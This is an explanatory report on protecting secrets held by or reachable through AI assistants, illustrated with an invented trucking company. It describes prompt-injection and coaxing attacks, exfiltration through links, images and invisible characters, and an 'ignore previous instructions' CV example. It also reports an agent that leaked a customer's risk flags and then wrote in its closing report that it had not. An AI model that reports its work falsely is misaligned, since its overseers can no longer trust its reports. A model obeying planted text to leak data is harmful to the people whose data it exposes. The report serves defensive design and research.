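# AI assistants that are never given secrets: declassified data, delayed disclosure and human escalation

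## What it means for an assistant to hold a secret

An AI assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language and increasingly does tasks for them, such as looking up orders, booking appointments and writing email. It is built on a large language model, which takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Businesses connect assistants to company records because an assistant without records can answer only general questions. These records usually contain information that some of the assistant's users should not see.

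A conventional database releases or withholds a row according to fixed rules. A language model has no such rules, and its output depends on all the text it is given, including text from outsiders. Coaxing means getting an assistant to reveal a secret by persuasion or trickery, either in conversation or through text it reads. Designers can make the assistant better at refusing, or they can keep the information from it. Most of the difficulty lies in balancing secrecy against usefulness, because an assistant with less information can do less.

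The example throughout is an invented trucking company whose assistant answers customers by chat and e-mail. A few of its loads are phones or medicines, which thieves want. The company must protect the live positions of valuable loads, the rate each customer has negotiated, and its drivers' home addresses. A hijacker would pay for the positions, and a customer who learned a competitor's rate would demand the same one. A stranger could use an address to turn up at a driver's home.

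### How information gets in

Some of this information enters the model during training, before any customer uses the assistant. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Parts of that text can be recovered from the model afterwards, which researchers call memorization. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed that commercial models can reproduce long passages of books from their training.

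For a company the more pressing case is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on the company's own material. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) write in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* that a model fine-tuned on internal e-mail or customer records "is itself a copy of that data", and anyone who can query it has a way to reach the data without going through the original database. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes an employee, Bob, who may not open certain files but may use the model his employer fine-tuned on them. The file permissions do not restrict what he can get from the model. If the freight company fine-tuned a model on ten years of customer correspondence, the model might well absorb some contract rates, and nobody would have a list of which. Removing them is hard. The exact method, according to the US National Institute of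 Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), is to retrain the model without the records, from scratch or from a saved checkpoint.

Everything else comes in through the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of attacks on language models, divides the context into a system prompt, a user message and segments of data. The system prompt holds instructions from the operator, which is whoever runs the assistant. It precedes every conversation, and customers normally do not see it. Operators are sometimes careless about what they write there. If the freight company's prompt includes the largest discount the assistant may offer, that figure is present in every conversation.

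The data segments are more varied. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context before the model replies. The customer's wording therefore affects which passages are added. Assistants also have tools, which are functions that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The freight assistant might have one tool that takes a shipment number and returns a delivery date, and another that returns the truck's coordinates.

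Memory brings text back from earlier sessions. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes assistants that write notes to storage outside the context and load them later. This is useful on long jobs, but Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that data stored in one session can surface in another, in front of a different user. A related technique, compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary, and a secret can remain in the summary after the original text is gone.

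Lastly, there is the conversation itself, including files the user uploads and the assistant's earlier replies. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, treat the assistant's own output as an input like any other. So if the freight assistant quotes a rate once, the rate stays in the context for the rest of the exchange unless software removes it.

### Secrets, and the difference between holding and reaching

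In this report, a secret is information that at least one person who can influence the assistant is not entitled to learn. Whether something is a secret therefore depends on who can influence the assistant.

Entitlement to information varies from person to person. A freight company's customer is entitled to know its own contract rate, but the company's assistant must still treat that rate as a secret because other customers use the same assistant. Siu and colleagues represent this with a graph of permissions in which user A has a link to A's calendar and none to B's. They note that the same disclosure can be proper customer service or a privacy violation depending on those links. Purpose can matter too. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

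The words "able to influence" are easier to overlook. Suppose the freight company runs a second assistant, only for its dispatchers. Dispatchers may see every truck on the map, so the live positions are not secrets for that assistant. Then someone connects it to the company's public inbox to sort incoming mail. Anyone who can send an e-mail can now give it text to read, so the positions have become secrets even though the data and the users haven't changed.

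An assistant holds a secret if the secret is in the model's context or the model learned it in training. It can reach a secret if one of its tools, searches or memories would bring the secret into context.

The information in an assistant's context often differs from the information it can retrieve with its tools. At the start of a chat, the freight assistant's context might contain a greeting, some rules about tone and a description of its tools, but no truck's position. One of those tools returns coordinates, so the assistant can add any truck's position to its context with a single call. An auditor who read only the opening context would find nothing sensitive and miss the problem.

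This arrangement is common, and there are good reasons for it unrelated to secrecy. Models handle long contexts less reliably than short ones, so Anthropic describes a "just in time" approach in which the assistant keeps only references (file paths, stored queries, links) and loads the data when a task calls for it. For secrecy, the only change is that the assistant can reach the information instead of holding it. Even the references can reveal something. Anthropic observes that file names, folders and timestamps help an assistant guess what a file is for, and they can help an outsider do the same. Lahjouji and Colaco make a similar point about databases, where the names of tables and columns reveal what an organisation records about people. If a file is named after a medicine, a depot and a day of the week, a thief can learn most of what matters without opening it.

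An assistant's reach tends to be wider than anyone intended. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, assistants often have broader permissions than any single task requires, so one that goes astray can access far more than its current task needs. If a search turns up a document containing a password, and the assistant has a tool that can log in, it can also reach whatever the password opens. Other models can extend its reach further. Anthropic describes sub-agents, helper models that work through a large body of material and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main assistant then holds only the summary, but if it can go back and ask for details, it can reach the rest.

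A system can also limit which data an assistant can access in each session. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a furniture shop's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest blocking its access to all other customers' data during each session, so the same model would have access to different data depending on the customer.

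### The two attackers

One attacker is the person in the conversation, who may be a real customer or someone posing as one. This attacker needs no technical skill and only has to send messages and read the replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a user who asks a booking assistant for a table for three at nine o'clock and, in the same message, asks whether a friend has any bookings that week, saying it is for a surprise party. At the freight company, a caller might claim to be the new receptionist at a warehouse and ask how far away the truck is.

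The other attacker writes text that reaches the assistant through a web page, an e-mail, an attached document or the output of a tool, and never speaks to the assistant directly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a recruitment example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. At the freight company, anyone who can fill in a shipment's delivery-notes field is in the same position.

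An attacker who plants text for an assistant to read usually cannot see the reply, so the text has to make the assistant both retrieve the secret and send it to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The reply can include a link for the user to click, with the data in the web address, or an image whose address carries the data and which the user's software fetches without a click. An assistant that writes e-mail can encode the data in invisible characters. NIST notes that the user is often the victim in such cases. Users can also unknowingly give the assistant the planted text themselves, by pasting it from a web page that the attacker controls.

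Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it depart from what its operator or user intended. The term dates from 2022, and its scope varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* applies it only to text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. NIST also includes direct injection, which comes from the user, alongside indirect injection, which comes from someone who controls material the model reads. The wider usage suits the subject of secrets better because either attacker could obtain the driver's address. Coaxing is defined by its aim, getting a secret revealed, while an injection may have another aim, such as getting the attacker a job interview. An injection also differs from a jailbreak, which Damianakis and Psounis define as an attack on the model's own safety training to obtain content that its developer trained it to refuse. A driver's address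 isn't such content, because only the freight company's rules make it off limits.

Injection works because a language model has no separate channel for commands. David C explains that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions, and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into using its privileges. AI companies publish an order of authority in which, as Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, the operator's prompt outranks the user's message, and retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. Developers train their models to respect that order, but no mechanism in the model enforces it.

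### Good behaviour and absence

There are two different ways to keep a secret. The first relies on the assistant's good behaviour. The assistant has the secret or can access it, and the designers count on its instructions or training to stop it from telling. Filters that scan replies for forbidden content also belong in this category, because the assistant can still reach the secret and the filter has to detect it in the reply.

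The other way is to make sure the assistant neither holds the secret nor can reach it. No request can then get the secret out of the assistant, even if the model is gullible or a new attack appears. NIST mentions the option of designing systems on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. David C likewise puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time than on attempts to keep hostile text out. He passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the dispatchers' assistant would lose access to the map whenever it opened a stranger's e-mail.

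A secret that an assistant doesn't hold is still not absent if the assistant can look it up. If the freight assistant can call the coordinates tool for any truck, protecting a truck's location depends on how the assistant behaves when a plausible stranger asks for it. A secret that the assistant holds but never states is not absent either. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a secret in the context can leave traces in replies that look harmless.

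Keeping a secret out of an assistant's reach is also harder than it sounds, because information is rarely in only one place. The freight company might block access to its table of contract rates but still let the assistant look up any customer's invoices and mileages. If the company charges by the mile, the assistant can calculate a customer's rate by dividing the invoice amount by the mileage.

The company also can't withhold everything, because the assistant would then have nothing to tell anyone, so it treats each kind of information differently. The assistant can never reach drivers' home addresses through any tool, search or memory. It can look up contract rates only as averages over many customers, and the positions of valuable loads only after a day's delay. These averages and delayed positions are examples of what security researchers call declassification, the deliberate release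 of information derived from a secret. Staff handle requests to change a delivery address, since a thief who can redirect a truck doesn't need to know where it is.

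## Why telling an assistant to keep a secret is not enough

The easiest way to protect a secret is to tell the assistant not to reveal it. The freight company could let its assistant look up drivers' home addresses and add a sentence to the system prompt forbidding it to reveal them. This would work most of the time. The argument against relying on it has three premises: a model draws no firm line between its instructions and the other text it receives, attackers can retry and adapt, and filters cannot recognise every form in which a secret might leak. If these are all true, the company should assume that anyone who can influence the assistant's context can obtain anything in that context and anything the assistant can reach.

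This is a design assumption. It doesn't mean that every caller who asks for an address will get one, and it may prove too pessimistic if tests cast doubt on its premises.

### No firm line between instructions and other text

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, the language most databases use, into a form field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warns that prompt injection may never have such a fix. Training a model to favour the operator's instructions makes it more likely to follow them but doesn't guarantee that it will, so the model remains what he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". The operator can reduce the risk of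 manipulation and limit the damage, but David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

A strong enough preference might still protect the secret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences meant to strengthen that preference. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to each defence. In the automated attacks, a program generated candidate texts, scored how close each came to working, and used the best ones to write the next batch.

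One defence, Spotlighting, marks the trusted part of the context and tells the model to attend to it. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed collection of known ones succeeded, but more than 95% of the tailored attacks succeeded against both defences. Training did no better, as the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, rose from 2% to 96%. With a similar defence called StruQ, the attack worked in every case the team tried. The texts that succeeded against these trained models mostly imitated messages from the system's operator.

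These experiments measured whether an attacker could redirect the model to another task, and revealing a secret is only one such task. They also used models that are now old. But they show that a model can appear to separate instructions from data on a standard test when it hardly does.

### The Singapore and Korea tests

A rule can also fail when nobody has planted anything. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea studied this together in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026. They gave three unnamed large models 12 routine jobs, such as processing a refund or preparing for a new employee's first day. The models had working tools for e-mail, files and databases, which contained information that the job did not call for or that some recipients should not see. Another model played the user. Each institute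 built its own version of the tests and ran every job ten times with each model, for a total of 720 runs.

The model that played the user also graded the runs by answering 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per job, such as whether any e-mail contained a particular kind of password. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with 99.3% of the grades in Singapore's version and 95.6% in Korea's.

No model completed all the jobs both correctly and safely. Between 15% and 58% of runs had no correctness or safety errors, depending on the model, the institute and the set of jobs. Scores on individual safety questions were much higher, from 80% to 100%, so the typical bad run had only one or two mistakes, but one mistake is enough to expose a secret.

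In one job, a customer with a delayed laptop order used no technical tricks but kept asking for the supplier's name and prices, which the assistant had been told to withhold. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models handled the delivery question perfectly all ten times, but failed at least one safety question each time. The third model passed every safety question but made a few more mistakes with the delivery.

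In a stranger failure, the assistant was handling a refund for a customer who had an internal risk flag, so company policy required a supervisor's review. Staff were not to tell the customer about the flag. The assistant stated this policy correctly in its written reasoning. A few messages later, it sent the customer a summary suitable only for a supervisor, listing the critical risk level, the watchlist status and staff concerns about past refunds. In its closing report, it wrote that it had told the customer about the review "without revealing internal risk flags", so a manager who read only that report would have recorded a success.

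Some models leak less than others. The best of the three passed every safety question in all 60 of Singapore's runs of the six jobs Singapore designed. On the six Korean jobs, though, the same model had a clean safety record in only 60% of the runs it finished, again in Singapore's version. Good behaviour on one kind of work was a poor guide to behaviour on another, and the freight company's work would be different from both.

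### Attackers who retry and adapt

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, held a contest to test whether a model could keep a secret in its system prompt. The organisers, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams first built defences around a model whose system prompt contained a secret string, then attacked each other's defences in more than 137,000 conversations. Every defence failed at least once. The models of 2024 were much easier to fool than today's, so the contest is mostly of historical interest, but its scoring was realistic because an attacker needs to succeed only once to get the secret.

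Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero because their designers had tested them with old or generic attacks. Tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also ran a contest with over 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Some of these results overstate what a stranger in a chat window could do, because the team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacking program could see a detector's confidence score, which no customer would see.

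Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, tracked how attacks and defenses adapted to each other round by round. One simulated assistant, the defender, had somebody's private information, such as details of an alleged crime. Another, the attacker, tried to get it by e-mail or message. A separate model read the transcripts and alternately rewrote the attacker's instructions to extract more information and the defender's instructions to stop the new attack. They measured "leak velocity", which is 100% if everything leaks in the defender's first action, 0% if nothing ever leaks, and in between if the leak comes later.

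Plain requests produced a leak velocity of 3.4% in the five scenarios used for the search. This rose to 76.0% when the attacker claimed that the person concerned had already consented and that the matter was urgent. A new rule requiring the defender to get explicit confirmation from that person cut it to 2.5%. The attacker then posed as that person and forged the confirmation, which raised it to 42.2%. A stricter procedure, which checked the sender's identity at each step, brought it down to 7.1%. Zhang and Yang had trouble finding another attack that would raise it again.

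The defence won the last round, and with a stronger model as the defender the final figure was zero, which is decent evidence that better instructions help. But each set of instructions worked much less well against the next attack than against the one that had prompted it, and the freight company would have no way to tell which round it was in. The successful impersonation was also crude. The message came from the attacker's own account, which Zhang and Yang think would never fool a person. In a small test with a real browser assistant running GPT-5.1 and a live e-mail account, it worked in three of five tries. Ordinary software can check who sent a message without relying on a model's judgement, and a plausible story won't get a message from the wrong address past that check.

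### What filters miss

A company can add filters that check the model's input for signs of an attack and its output for the secret.

An output filter that searches for a driver's exact address will probably miss a translation, a description of how to get there, or an address split across several replies. Numbers are even harder to protect, because they can leak without appearing in any reply. Suppose a competitor knows that a customer's rate is between $1.01 and $5.00 a mile, in whole cents, which leaves 400 possibilities. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁹ = 512 possibilities, so nine honest answers about whether the rate is above some figure would be enough to reveal the exact rate. Because no single answer contains the rate, a filter would have to work out what the whole conversation implies, which takes about as much judgment as the assistant itself needs.

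David C advises against input filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. A trained model used as a filter can generalise beyond fixed phrases, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now look like social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. To catch one, the filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI describes a 2025 e-mail that read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and worked half the time in testing.

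Nasr and colleagues tested four commercial or published detectors. Their attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a lot of legitimate mail. The researchers still recommend detectors as a way to block unsophisticated attempts using few resources.

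Filters are also good at catching accidental leaks. In the refund case, the assistant copied the risk fields into its message almost word for word, and a simple search for those field names would have stopped it. The premise holds when someone is trying to extract the secret, but it is much weaker when the leak is due to carelessness.

### The case for trusting the model

The case against trusting assistants with secrets may weaken as models improve. OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to make it send information from a conversation to an outsider, and that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model's training leads it to refuse. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human employee would. Companies trust employees with secrets even though people can be tricked too. If an assistant were more reliable than the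 employee it replaced, it would seem odd to withhold the same information from it.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge requests better than people. For *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025) generated e-mails in which employees ask for confidential information, half of them with a legitimate claim to it. A small model fine-tuned on over 1,500 such examples made the right decision on up to 98% of a 300-message test set. Twenty-three master's students judged 20 of the messages and were right 79% of the time when they could see the relevant rule and 56% when they couldn't.

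The result supports the objection less than it first appears to. The study excluded forged identities and trickery, so it measured judgment about honest requests and provides little evidence about resistance to dishonest ones. An answer counted as right if it matched a label written by another model, and the fine-tuned model, unlike the students, had learned from labels written by that same model. Even at 98% accuracy, an assistant that decided 500 requests a day would get ten of them wrong, although some of those errors would be refusals of people who should have had the information.

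The results for newer commercial models are stronger evidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses before release, partly because its latest models were already scoring near the maximum on the usual robustness tests.

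TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, as did 3.77% of its indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that by October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded. The direct rate is impressive, but it applies to a customer typing into the freight company's chat. An attack that a stranger writes in the delivery-notes field is indirect, and indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often.

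This large improvement is real, and the results from 2024 and 2025 alone make the situation look worse than it now is. But a test in which every attack fails does not show that the true success rate is zero. If 129 independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level), and that assumes the trials are a fair sample of what attackers will try, which they usually aren't. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which no attack on Anthropic's coding assistant succeeded in 720 runs. A researcher's targeted attempt then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test published in November 2026, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an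 interest in that finding.

Software outside the model also provides part of the protection. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's own report, says that 31.5% of attacks on a browser assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded against the model alone, and 0.5% succeeded with the surrounding safeguards switched on. A more capable model does not always leak less. The trade publication LeadDev describes a study of business assistants in which the leading models broke confidentiality norms in up to 51% of cases. The more capable models leaked more, partly because they were better at finding and combining information. Developers might reduce such leaks by training an assistant to be loyal to its operator, though that has its own drawbacks.

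OpenAI recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation does limited harm, rather than relying on training. It compares this to a shop capping the refunds one employee can grant. ChatGPT has a separate check for cases where the model has been manipulated into sending information to an outsider. The check either asks the user first or blocks the transfer.

### How small failure rates add up

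Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 1,000, that chance is about 63%. An attacker can easily send a thousand messages with a program, and the messages needn't all come from the same attacker. At GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks, 24 independent attempts would be enough for an even chance of at least one success.

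Real attempts are not independent, however, and published results show how much this affects success rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers a model with a much lower single-attempt rate. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

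| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 100 | 10% | near zero |

The formula is too pessimistic every time, probably because a success rate is an average over very different situations. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on one assistant in a thousand and never work on the other 999. Its average success rate is 0.1%, but sending it 1,000 times to one randomly chosen assistant still has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding, because repeating the attack doesn't change the result. Similarly, a model that has learned to resist one kind of trick will tend to keep resisting it.

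An operator can also stop the sequence early. David C recommends logging what the assistant does and watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. The freight company could block an account after a few suspicious requests, or pass the conversation to a person.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try, as in the false-consent simulations, where applying the formula to the opening 3.4% would have underestimated the risk. An attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of the setup, using the same commercial model and invented data, and approach the freight company only once the attack works, so the company's logs would show one attempt. A method that works once can also work on every assistant built the same way.

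The 63% is therefore best read as an illustration of scale. Nobody knows the true figure for a particular assistant, because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try, and the company controls neither. It does control how much harm a single successful attack would do. If a customer talks the assistant into revealing next week's discount, the company loses a little money and can change the discount, whereas a driver whose address has leaked would have to move house.

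## Limiting what the assistant can reach, and letting it use data it cannot read

If a leaked address would force a driver to move house, the freight company should make sure that nobody can get the address even by tricking the assistant. A good starting point is the rule David C passes on, that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. David C also suggests judging a design by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and asking what the worst outcome would be. The company can accept a design that would let a customer look up only their own shipments, but not one that would let them look up any truck, however reliably the model declines such requests.

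The rule is a version of least privilege, an old principle in computer security that gives each person or program only the access its job requires. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count as a violation any action beyond the smallest set needed to do what the user asked, but they concede that nobody usually knows this set in advance. "Where is my delivery?" needs one lookup, but a complaint about last month's invoices might need a dozen, and the model works out which ones as it goes. It is therefore easier to set privileges by person than by request, so that the assistant can do for a customer only what the customer could do on the company's website.

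### Noninterference

Noninterference is the property that changing the secret changes nothing an outsider can observe. For example, two copies of the freight company might differ only in whether a truckload of phones is near Denver or near Omaha. If the assistant satisfies noninterference, a customer who sends the same messages to both companies cannot tell which one is answering.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two replies can differ by chance, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let s and s′ be any two values of the secret, m the customer's messages, and r everything the customer sees in return. Noninterference requires that P(r | s, m) = P(r | s′, m) for every r and m. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker property for programs written in a small language they designed for assistants.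 The weaker property lets the secret affect whether a program finishes. For programs that always finish, the two properties are the same.

The simplest way to satisfy the equation is to ensure that nothing serving the customer takes the truck's position as an input. The replies then cannot depend on the position, so repeated attempts to extract it don't help. The definition also covers less obvious leaks, such as a contract rate that can be worked out from invoices, because a different rate would produce different invoices.

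### Checks outside the model

Suppose the freight assistant has a tool for looking up orders. In a careless design, the model fills in the customer number, so a customer who claims to be from another firm and quotes its number may get that firm's orders. In a better design, the model can't set the number, because the company's software takes it from the customer's login and adds it to every lookup. The customer may still fool the model about who they are, but the tool will return only their own firm's orders.

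As a second check, an administrator can attach a condition to a database table so that any query made under a customer's login returns only that customer's rows. This is most useful when the assistant writes its own queries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that queries a company's databases and writes Python code to analyse the results. They recommend running the code in a sandbox, a closed environment with few outside connections, but warn that data can still leak through the analysis itself. The condition on the table keeps other customers' rows from reaching the analysis.

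The assistant's memory should be limited in the same way. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home assistant that served both an owner and guests. In their attack, the owner asked the assistant to read the guests' messages, which included a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack was still practical against a model trained to resist injections. They conclude that each user's context must be kept separate. The freight company should keep a separate store of notes and past conversations for each customer, and the login should determine which store the assistant can search. When a job requires mixing contexts, as when the owner wants to hear a guest's message, the door tool would be switched off under the NCSC's rule while the model reads the message.

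These checks are only as reliable as the login, because a thief with a customer's password has that customer's privileges. E-mail has no login, so a message from an unverified address should get only a stranger's privileges.

### Secrets in trained weights

All of these checks happen when software fetches a record, but a model's weights contain no separate records. Fine-tuning on ten years of customer letters slightly adjusts a great many weights, and the model uses those weights for every reply, whoever is asking. It does this without a database lookup or tool call that software could block, so file permissions couldn't keep Bob from accessing what his employer's fine-tuned model had learned.

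The safe rule is to give people access to a fine-tuned model only if they are entitled to read everything in its training data. A company can follow this rule by training separate models for separate clearances. The freight company might train one model on public material for customers, another that adds dispatch records for dispatchers, and a third that adds contracts for sales managers. Each person's login then determines which model they can use, and customers cannot extract contract rates because their model was not trained on them.

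Fine-tuning a separate model for each level of access works for a few levels of staff, each entitled to everything the level below may see. Customers each have their own secrets, so 200 customers would need 200 models. If clearances overlap, k kinds of restricted material can be combined in up to 2ᵏ ways, so ten kinds could require 1,024 models. Separate models also don't protect secrets that arrive in the context. It is usually simpler to fine-tune on material that every user may read, such as procedures and house style, and to supply the rest through tools that check who is asking.

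### Using data without reading it

Some jobs need data that the customer may not see. For example, a courier needs a driver's address to deliver to their house, but the assistant that books the courier doesn't have to read the address.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues developed six design patterns to help assistants resist prompt injection. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Several of the patterns can also help keep secrets.

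The most restrictive approach is a fixed menu of actions. The model reads the customer's message and picks an item from a list that the developers wrote, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. Ordinary software carries out the action and sends the result straight to the customer, so the model never sees it. A customer who fools the model can only make it pick a different item from the list. But the assistant can't combine two results or answer a question the developers didn't anticipate.

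A looser pattern lets the model see the results of its tool calls, but makes it commit to a list of calls before it sees any. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then e-mail the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the e-mail's text. The plan can also be a computer program, which allows more complicated jobs.

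Simon Willison proposed the pattern that matters most for secrets, which uses two models. The planning model receives the request and can call tools, but doesn't read the sensitive or untrusted data. The quarantined model reads that data and has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answer and gives the planning model only a handle, a name it can pass on without seeing the answer. When the planning model uses the handle in a tool call, the software substitutes the real value.

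Passwords are the easiest data to treat this way, because a model never needs to reason about one. For example, when the assistant asks to open a carrier's booking site, other software supplies the login. Hiding the password does not limit what the assistant can do with the account, so the account also needs narrow permissions.

The last pattern removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. Suppose a customer asks for a quote and adds an instruction to take 90% off. The model turns the message into a database query for current prices, the software deletes the message, and the model writes the reply from the query and its results. The discount instruction is gone unless part of it ended up in the query. The model still reads the results, so they must contain only what the customer may see.

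### A request with handles

Suppose a customer's warehouse manager writes in the chat that Tuesday's driver left his reading glasses in the office. The manager wants the freight company to courier them to the driver's home.

1. The planning model calls a tool that finds the driver for that delivery. The software checks that the delivery belongs to this customer, stores the driver's file and returns the handle DRIVER_FILE.
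2. The file is free text, and the current address is in a note about the driver moving in with his sister. The planning model asks the quarantined model to find the address. The software passes the file to the quarantined model and stores the answer as HOME_ADDRESS.
3. The planning model calls the courier tool, with the warehouse as the collection point and HOME_ADDRESS as the destination.
4. The software applies a rule that home addresses may go to the courier firm and nowhere else. It then substitutes the real address and makes the booking.
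5. The courier's confirmation repeats the address, so the software stores the confirmation under another handle and gives the planning model only the collection time.
6. The planning model tells the manager that the courier will come at three.

If the manager then asks where the driver lives, the planning model can only give him the words HOME_ADDRESS. If he persuades it to put the handle in a reply, the software should refuse to fill it in, because the chat is not a permitted destination. The fifth step is easy to forget, and the address can also leak outside the software. The courier needs a label with a barcode instead of an address, or the manager could read the address off the parcel. If the price depends on distance, it should stay hidden too.

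### Labels on data

The rule about home addresses works only if the software can still recognise an address after a model has copied it into an e-mail or summarised it. Information-flow control does this by labelling data, copying the labels to anything derived from that data, and checking them before each action. Two well-known systems that apply it to assistants are CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and Microsoft's FIDES.

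*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, the system it builds on. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tool, its input values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning whether it comes from a trusted source. When the assistant combines data, the restrictions from every source's labels apply to the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. By the same rule, no customer could use a model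 fine-tuned on confidential letters from 200 customers.

FIDES's two basic policies allow an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and allow data to go out only if every recipient may read it. The first policy alone gives a form of robust declassification. FIDES hides a tool's result behind a handle only if reading it would tighten the label on the planning model's context, so the model can still read everything else. When the plan depends on hidden text, the planning model can query the quarantined model for one of a few fixed answers, such as yes or no to whether an e-mail requests a meeting. A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, since a bare yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

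Neither system guarantees noninterference. Costa and colleagues aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from flowing directly to an outsider but does not cover what the outsider can infer from the assistant's choice of tools. They argue that noninterference would be too strict, because once the assistant had read any secret, it could take almost no action that an outsider might notice.

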